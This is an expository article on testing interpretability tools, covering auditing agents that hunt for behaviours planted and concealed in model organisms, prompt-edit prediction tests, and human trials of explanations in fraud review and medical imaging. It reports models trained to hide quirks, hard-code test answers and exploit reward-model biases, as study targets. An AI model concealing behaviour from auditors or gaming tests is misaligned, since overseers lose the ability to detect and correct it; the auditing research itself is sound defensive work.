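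The researchers planted a behaviour by training the model either on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it or on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. They concealed the behaviour either with ordinary training on answers that don't reveal it or with KTO, which also penalises answers that reveal it.

The agent, which runs on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a target model, may use one additional tool, and then makes ten guesses. A language model counts the run as a success if any guess describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target model and tool. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. A tool's uplift is the agent's success rate with that tool minus this figure.

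In each of the three best tools, another language model wrote many varied prompts to make the target depart from its usual behaviour, and none of the three used activations. The best had the target continue plain text outside the chat format and raised success to 58.0 per cent. Another had the target write the user's side of the conversation. One target, which gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, wrote messages from users who said they worked there. These messages gave the agent the clue it needed to find the behaviour, which none of the tools that read or changed activations had helped it find.

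Those activation-based tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had made the target:

| How the behaviour got into the model | How the model learned to conceal it | Average uplift from activation-based tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Ordinary training | 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Ordinary training | Roughly none |
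| Documents describing it | KTO | −3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | KTO | −3.8 percentage points |

A tool can do harm by distracting the agent. Steering towards honesty, for example, often made models admit to faults they did not have. The agent then pursued these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. In other cases the tool produced useful evidence, but the agent did not use it. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and think it may narrow as agents improve.

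The tools also had some clear successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the version trained on documents with ordinary concealment, the agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either of two prompting tools.

### Flaws that are easier to find than real ones

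The table also shows why success with planted flaws may not carry over to other flaws. Most model organisms are made by *narrow fine-tuning*, a short period of extra training on material about a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that such training leaves traces in the model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text.

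Researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the differences in activations at the first five positions of each text. They then translated these averages into words and used them to steer the model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model began a text on cake-baking methods. An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training in 91 per cent of 33 model organisms. The best agent without it did so in 39 per cent, even though it could ask the models 50 questions and the other agent could ask only five.

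Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by always favouring cake. When they removed this constant bias, the models predicted the cake documents less well, and two of the three models they examined predicted unrelated text better. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace. A flaw that a commercial model picks up during such training might therefore be much harder to identify from its activations.

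AuditBench lists narrow fine-tuning among its limitations, citing Minder and colleagues. It responds by using a variety of models, arguing that a benchmark with a single training recipe would create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily interpretability methods can find it. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any military context. For each quirk they used seven training methods and adjusted them until the models displayed it about equally often. The interpretability methods' best and worst results for the same quirk still often differed widely, although a method ought to find equally strong quirks about equally easily. The training method that made one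 quirk easiest to find might not do so for another. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so the gaps were probably not due to chance.

The largest effect came from distillation, in which a new model learns the quirk only from the answers of a model that already has it. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of attempts on the original models and 16.3 per cent on the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original models also learned the unnatural style of their training texts, which the distilled models were not trained on. Their models have only about a billion weights, so the size of the effect may differ in large ones.

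Making planted flaws more realistic is difficult. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing in unrelated training data, and they found that even one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably. When Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of both, the activation oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason for it, because it changes how the models write out their reasoning. In their models, which had learned biases about patients' sex, age or race, bullet lists appeared in 11.1 per cent of reasoning texts after chat data was added, compared with 1.5 per cent in the original model.

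They also found that a planted flaw can be unrealistically hard to find. The training that installs a quirk may also damage the model's general abilities. Among 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, those that had kept more general knowledge had quirks that were easier to read with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words (the correlation was 0.76). In the medical models, the relationship depended on the bias, and better-preserved models sometimes revealed less. These correlations don't prove that the damage hid the quirks, but a method that fails on a damaged model might have worked on an undamaged one.

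Wang and colleagues propose repairing the damage by averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*<sub>original</sub> + *q* *W*<sub>trained</sub>

The model keeps all of its new training at *q* = 1 and none of it at *q* = 0. For one model with an age bias, lowering *q* to 0.8 moved its medical accuracy and style of reasoning back towards the original model's without weakening the bias.

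Sometimes a model barely shows the flaw that was planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues had released alongside their main set. A model qualified if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the untrained model did. Only seven qualified, so an auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been right.

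### What a pass or a failure is worth

The strength of the evidence from a test result depends on how often good and bad methods would each produce it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method good enough for real audits passes an easy test 95% of the time, and a method too weak for them passes 70% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the method is good by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, while a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth. Failures on easy tests are therefore usually more informative than passes. Random networks and narrowly fine-tuned models are both easy cases, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to detect a subtle flaw in a commercial model.

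On a hard test, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. If good methods pass 30% of the time and weak ones 5%, a pass multiplies the odds that a method is good by six, while a failure reduces them by only about a quarter. The AuditBench models trained on conversations and then with KTO are a hard test, since no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A method that did well on them, or on distilled models, would deserve more attention than one that can detect that a model was trained on 40,000 documents about cake.

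A failure counts against the method only if the testers have confirmed that the model shows the planted behaviour and otherwise works properly, and that the investigator used the tool sensibly. A pass justifies relying on the method for flaws of similar strength that got into similar models in a similar way. A developer auditing a new commercial model doesn't know whether its flaws, if it has any, meet that description. Sheshadri and colleagues admit that nobody knows which of their training recipes produces models most like future ones. Planting more flaws will not settle this, because the comparison needs some flaws that nobody planted.

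## Tests on behaviour that nobody planted

Ordinary conversations contain many flaws that nobody planted. In one, a user wanted an explanation of an animation script that contained the function

randomNum(max, min) = floor(*r* × max) + min

where *r* is a random number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and "floor" rounds down. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

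Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, traced the mistake by editing the prompt. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b", with everything else unchanged, cut the error rate to 1 response in 30. The rate was about 57 per cent with "upper" and "lower", and about 20 per cent with "range" and "offset". Deleting the rest of the script made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained the two parameters only lowered the rate to about 73 per cent. Apparently, names that suggest the ends of a range influence the model more than the arithmetic does. Because the flaw is real and there is good evidence about its cause, it can serve as a test for interpretability methods.

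### From a conversation to a tested claim

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of detective work in four steps.

1. *Sample.* The model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About nine in ten prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rest involve tools or standing instructions.
2. *Screen.* A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses to a prompt. It then writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
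3. *Investigate.* An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs roughly 10 to 15 such experiments, some of them to rule out rival causes.
4. *Verify.* A judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10 go into the test.

An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Opus model. Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the ground truth, because the explanations an investigation produces can still be partly wrong. They turn each investigation into up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between.

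Because the gap is wide, few labels depend on chance. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after it, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 13 percentage points. Renaming "max" and "min" changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim can safely be labelled true. The false claims are also somewhat plausible, since the agent had selected each of them for testing.

Further filters removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that a second agent could not reproduce. That left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

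### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Counterfactual simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation helps somebody predict what a model will do on altered versions of an input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual test. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's answer, *x*′ the altered input and *e* the explanation. A predictor *P* guesses the model's answer to *x*′ twice:

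first guess = *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

second guess = *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

An explanation has helped if a predictor guesses the model's behaviour correctly more often with it than without it. The result depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. In a side experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate by misleading them with confident, often wrong details.

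In the main experiment, the output of an interpretability tool replaced *e*. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. It could also call one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, it chose a stretch of the conversation and asked a question about the activations there. With a natural language autoencoder, it picked up to 32 positions per call and received a description of the activations at each. The sparse autoencoder worked the same way, but returned the 15 most active features at each position with their labels.

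All three tools had worked in auditing games. Members of the team had also helped write the papers that introduced activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so the team had no obvious reason to want those two tools to fail.

The table gives the AUROC on the claims about Gemma, including repeats of the experiment with predictors from two other companies:

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
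|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, whether or not it reasoned in writing before it answered. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and positions, restored all the claims they had filtered out, and had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't improve the predictions.

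### What the tools told the predictor

The tools did affect the predictor's verdicts. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 reversed its verdict on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

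One of the gains concerned a fragment of decompiled code, which Gemma wrongly explained as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would say the same about the fragment without the surrounding code. The autoencoder's descriptions of Gemma's explanation repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never decompilers. This suggested a memorised association, and the predictor correctly raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72.

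In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing the default eliminated the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that the default didn't matter.

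In both cases, as was typical, the descriptions mentioned relevant concepts, but the predictor had to work out what caused what. Karvonen and colleagues searched the descriptions for explicit statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour, and found one for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims but also for 30 per cent of false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

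### Why planted flaws may be easier

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the tools' better results on planted flaws to the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, that word may appear in its activations even when nobody has mentioned it. In the randomNum case, no unexpected word appears. The words "max" and "min" are plainly visible, and the hard part is knowing that they caused the error.

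An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this account. They gave AI agents a model that, like the one in Anthropic's auditing game, had been trained to exploit its reward model's biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of its behaviour without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned reward-model bias even when the prompt was a general question, and sometimes named a fictitious Oxford study from the model's training documents. An auditor would find such phrases suspicious in almost any conversation.

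The account is plausible, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test it directly, and the two kinds of test also involve different tasks. Unlike an investigator in an auditing game, their predictor starts with the behaviour and a possible cause, and only has to say whether that cause is the right one. Running the same prediction task on planted flaws could show whether their account or this difference in task explains the contrast. The contrast is also weaker than they suggest when they write that such tools provide "clear uplift" on planted flaws. In AuditBench, activation-based tools helped on average under only one of the four training recipes.

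### How far the result reaches

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out steering because the right answer depends on the outcome of an intervention, so a predictor that could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting it. Engineers at work don't have this restriction. The result therefore provides little evidence about steering, or about methods that trace a computation through a model's weights.

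It also covers only behaviour whose cause somebody can isolate by editing the prompt. A capable reader can often spot such causes in the text, so the tools had a strong baseline to beat. They did have some room to help, although nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score. After training on tens of thousands of claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B slightly outperformed Opus 4.8 on the unfiltered claims. Its advantage came from the examples rather than privileged access to its own workings, since a different model learned just as much from the same kind of data.

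Developers also don't need a tool to answer these particular questions, because they can make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and call the test a proxy. Developers most need interpretability where they have no other check, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The hope is that a tool that explains checkable behaviour well will deserve more trust where behaviour can't be checked, and that failure on the checkable cases is a bad sign for the harder ones.

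How bad a sign this is depends on whether the harder cases are harder for the tool as well as for its competitor. Someone who reads the conversation has most of the evidence when the cause of the behaviour is in the prompt. They have much less when the cause is a belief the model hasn't stated, and a tool that only reports what the model represents could add something there.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for the native language of people who had written essays in English. Qwen answered more accurately from an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own activations than from the essays. But Opus 4.8, given only the essays, did much better than Qwen did with either, so the autoencoder recovered information that a stronger model could get without it.

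Another of their tests dealt more directly with causes. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When the model chose a wrong answer, a judge decided from the autoencoder's description whether the mark was responsible. The researchers could check the judge's decision because they had also asked the question without the mark. When they let the autoencoder read many layers and earlier parts of the text, and rewarded accurate claims late in training, most of its other scores rose, but its score on this test did not.

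Bazzani and Mossing cite the null result to suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. If so, better descriptions won't help, and researchers will have to intervene or trace the computation. Another possibility is that training doesn't reward the right content. During longer training runs, scores on two of their tests fell even as the descriptions got better at reconstructing activations.

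### Suggesting causes and choosing between them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend natural language autoencoders mainly as a source of hypotheses, which an auditor then checks by other means. On that view, Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on the wrong task, because their predictor had to assess a hypothesis that someone else had thought of.

The best example comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user brought up vodka. The auditors suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language, and they found some when they looked.

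Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the causes could be guessed without the tool. They took four published cases, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Claude models, which could not have seen the published answers in training, for their five best explanations. They ran this ten times for each model on each case, and the published cause was always among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten runs. It was often the first guess, although Claude Opus 4.5 put it first only three times for the language switching.

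Four cases is a small sample, and people who know the answer may unintentionally hint at it in a description. On the other hand, the tool's developers chose to publish these examples, so they probably show the tool at its best.

An auditor with five guesses still has to choose which one to pursue. The references to Russian helped with that choice by making one explanation look much more likely. This is a real benefit, but in the main experiment the tools failed, on average, to help auditors choose between hypotheses. If an auditor can get plausible causes from a language model with almost no effort, a tool for explaining a known behaviour is worth using mostly when it helps the auditor choose between them.

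The defence is stronger when nobody has noticed a problem yet. A language model can't suggest causes for a behaviour until someone describes it, whereas an auditor could run an autoencoder over thousands of conversations and look for anything odd. Karvonen and colleagues accept this as a legitimate use, along with finding the quirks of deliberately altered models, but their experiment tested neither use.

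### Simpler methods as competitors

An AUROC of 0.81 might have looked like a success for the tools without the predictor that read only the conversation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had already shown how much a simple baseline can change the conclusion. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, and tested how well various methods could detect a concept in a text and how well they could make a model write about it.

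For detection, a language model wrote passages with and without the concept, including some that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, another model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

It is low if any one of them is low, so a model that writes "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over gets little credit.

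| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
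| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, detected concepts far better than a sparse autoencoder feature chosen by its label. This was partly because of the labels, which were written by a language model and tended to describe single words rather than broader ideas. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, its detection score nearly matched that of prompting, but its steering score did not improve. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept is not necessarily good for changing what the model writes.

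A close relative of the natural language autoencoder has the same weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blank et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which the relative's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations more accurately. So a description that identifies an activation is not necessarily the best guide to what the activation contains.

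One later study partly reverses the verdict on sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches that passed a check for likely influence on the output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On posts from several sites, steering scores came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting still had the higher overall score. In most cases the features also made the model write about the tagged topic almost as reliably as a prompt did, which is good evidence that the new labels describe what the features do.

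The comparison with LoRA is less secure. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, with its old concepts. Prompting did clearly better on their new labels than on the old ones, possibly because the new labels are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The researchers also selected concepts for which a good feature existed, while a developer usually starts with a concept, and the autoencoder may have no feature for it.

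## Explanations given to people: fraud review and medical images

In the experiments on edited prompts, a language model read the explanations. Many explanations go to people instead, such as a fraud analyst deciding whether to block a payment or a doctor deciding whether a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia.

### What a fair trial needs

Suppose the company wants to know whether highlighted words help its moderators overturn wrongful blocks. The moderators also see the classifier's score, which may account for any improvement, so the company needs to measure the effect of the highlights separately. It divides the blocked requests into groups at random. Moderators judge one group without help, another with the score, and a third with both the score and the highlighted words. The difference in results between the second and third groups is the uplift from the explanation. A fourth group, with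 words highlighted at random, serves as a placebo. If the moderators do just as well on that group as with the real highlights, the content of the real highlights made no difference.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) calls for tests with real professionals and real cases, as Doshi-Velez and Kim do, and adds that success should be measured by what the organisation cares about. Few studies meet all of these conditions. In a 2018 study it discusses, five anaesthetists looked for signs that patients would run short of oxygen during surgery. They did better with a system that gave both predictions and explanations than on their own judgement. This is good evidence for the system, but nobody saw the predictions alone, so the study couldn't show whether the explanations contributed anything.

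### Two trials with the same fraud analysts

A large online retailer uses a model that scores every order for fraud on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The system approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review the rest. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professional analysts 1,300 past orders from this middle band. The analysts judged 200 from the transaction details alone, 200 with the model's score, and 900 with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from three feature attribution methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six fields that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it.

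Half of the orders were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right half the time. The analysts were right 62.0 per cent of the time when they saw the transaction alone, 51.0 per cent when they also saw the score, and between 56.5 and 59.7 per cent when they were given explanations as well. Judging by these averages, a firm that shows its analysts the score should also show them an explanation.

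Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the trial with the same three analysts, retailer and model, but made it more realistic. They restored the real share of fraud among reviewed orders, 15 per cent, and let the analysts pass suspicious orders to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each of the seven arms had 500 orders, and two of the arms were placebos. One highlighted fields at random, and the other highlighted irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

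They also replaced accuracy with the share of revenue lost through wrong decisions. With the costs they settled on after consulting the analysts, it works out as

lost revenue = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders blocked + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

The figure of 4 is the value of the sale itself plus three times that value in future purchases. Wrongly blocking an order costs 0.8 of its value, because half of blocked customers give up on the purchase and one in ten never comes back (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). For a $100 order, approving a fraudulent one costs $300 and blocking a legitimate one costs $80.

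| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 trial | Accuracy, 2024 trial | Lost revenue, 2024 trial | Seconds per order, 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Plus score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Plus score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Plus score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Plus score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
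| Plus score and random fields | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Plus score and irrelevant fields | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

No explanation significantly reduced lost revenue or improved accuracy compared with the score alone, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per order, which costs the retailer money. The score saved 28 seconds per order, about 22 of them because the analysts passed fewer orders to senior colleagues. The share passed on fell from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent, and Amarasinghe and colleagues count each order passed on as 600 seconds.

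The accuracy column shows why the choice of measure matters. At a fraud rate of 15 per cent, an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts in any arm. The score raised accuracy mainly by reducing wrongful blocks. It didn't help the analysts catch more fraud, which costs the retailer most, so lost revenue barely changed.

The effect of the score on accuracy also reversed, from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of nearly 6. The second trial changed several things at once, so nobody can say which was responsible. The trials differ less on explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They call their conclusion "drastically different" and write that the earlier study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but the tests that Jesus and colleagues ran found no significant gain over the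 score alone. The earlier trial showed only an encouraging trend, which disappeared in the more realistic one.

The second trial found no evidence that the explanations were useful, but it did not show that they were useless. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so a few expensive ones could shift its result. Only three analysts took part, which was all the retailer had available. The arms also ran in sequence, with TreeSHAP the first explanation tested and the placebos last, so the analysts had time to learn to ignore unhelpful explanations.

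The questionnaire results show why users' opinions alone are not a good test of explanations. The share of orders on which analysts said they were sure of their decision was more than 10 percentage points higher with real explanations than with the score alone, but their decisions were no better. They could apparently tell sensible explanations from silly ones, since they were less confident with the placebos than with the real explanations, but their decisions with the placebos were no worse.

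One likely reason is that analysts review only the orders the model is unsure about. A faithful account of why an order scored 560 gives an analyst little information about whether the customer is committing fraud. In interviews, the analysts asked instead for information on how the highlighted fields related to past decisions.

### False cues that nobody suspects

An explanation that doesn't help with individual decisions might still help an engineer reject a bad model before anyone uses it. The usual example is a model that relies on a *false cue*, a feature that happens to occur with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

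Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such models on purpose. In one case, they trained a model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other cases, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background as the cue, and knee X-rays or dog photographs as the images. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the associated category more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

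When the X-ray contained the tag, the heat maps of a flawed model usually highlighted it. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may well look at X-rays without one, where the map has no tag to highlight. Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect even for someone who knew about them. The maps also raised false alarms, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model used it. For dog photographs with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the flawed model's maps scored 0.76, and those of a normal model that ignored the tag scored 0.73.

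The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the model might rely on a false cue, and others did not. These are the median ratings of the flawed model:

| What participants saw | Not warned about false cues | Warned |
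|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 |
| The training images with most influence on the prediction | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which measures how much a chosen concept affects the output | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. The other explanations made people more hesitant, but a rating of 3 is only the middle of the scale. The influential training images also lowered the unwarned group's rating of a normal model just as much. TCAV tests only the concepts somebody chooses, so it can confirm a suspicion about hospital tags but is unlikely to lead an engineer to suspect them in the first place.

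*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this result is. It proposes a way to score how well any kind of explanation reveals unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective. That could be right, since Adebayo and colleagues tested only a few methods, all on images. But a good score would show only that the explanation contains the information, not that an engineer would notice it.

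### Chest X-rays from the wrong hospital

False cues also get into models by accident. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. Their 408 COVID-19 images came from an online collection, mostly figures taken from scientific papers, and their 112,120 images without the disease came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources, even the style of lettering on the film, would therefore separate the two groups of patients perfectly.

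On new images from the same sources, the networks were almost perfect, but on images from hospitals in Valencia, Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the first collection. They had expected the Spanish images, in which both groups of patients came from the same region, to be safer, but the drop was similar. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports AUROCs above 0.99 for both training sets on images from the training sources, and of 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other collection. Simpler networks did no better, and the results did not improve when only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 were counted.

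Saliency maps helped show what had gone wrong. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. To test whether the letters affected the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues exchanged them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. This raised the predicted log-odds of disease by 13.85 in the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the log-odds by 5.63 in the positive one. Exchanging 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive ones, also raised the prediction.

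These maps revealed a cue that nobody had planted, which seems to contradict the experiment with dog breeds. But DeGrave and colleagues already suspected that the sources differed, knew which parts of an X-ray a radiologist would use, examined many images, and tested their guesses by intervening. DeGrave notes that several groups who had built COVID-19 detectors published one to three saliency maps each, and thinks so few were unlikely to expose errors. Saliency maps seem more useful for finding possible problems to investigate than for certifying that a model is sound.

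In the study by DeGrave and colleagues, near-perfect results at the first hospital were a poor guide to results at the second, because the networks relied on things that differed between the hospitals. The study also found that some misleading cues are present at more than one hospital, so a test at a second hospital may not expose them. The position of the patient differed between people with and without COVID-19 in both collections. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at hospitals they had never seen. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model that partly detects men will look like a good detector of the disease at both.

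A bad result at a second hospital is therefore easier to interpret than a good one. It shows that the model relied on something that was missing there, whereas a good result could mean either that the model recognises the disease or that the two hospitals share a cue. Swapping the letters on X-rays can help, because once investigators know that a model responds to a particular marker, they can check a third hospital's X-rays for it. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to use explanation methods before putting a medical model into clinical use. That requirement is reasonable if it covers the whole investigation, including the interventions.

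How common such cues are depends on how people collected the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between X-rays with and without COVID-19. It found them in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The problem isn't limited to COVID-19, and according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), adding more data doesn't necessarily fix it.

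### Clinicians with a biased model

If a hospital uses a biased model, explanations might still keep doctors from being misled by letting them see when a prediction rests on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested this, although nobody had established that it works.

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. According to MDedge, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible in each case. They saw two cases without help, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also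 saw image explanations.

Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. McKnight's Senior Living and HealthDay (2023) report how this changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even with explanations, clinicians did far worse than they would have with no model.

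These were written cases and no patient depended on the answers, so doctors treating real patients might be more careful or more hurried. But the result is unlikely to be due to too few participants or poorly chosen controls.

### A bad explanation or a misread one

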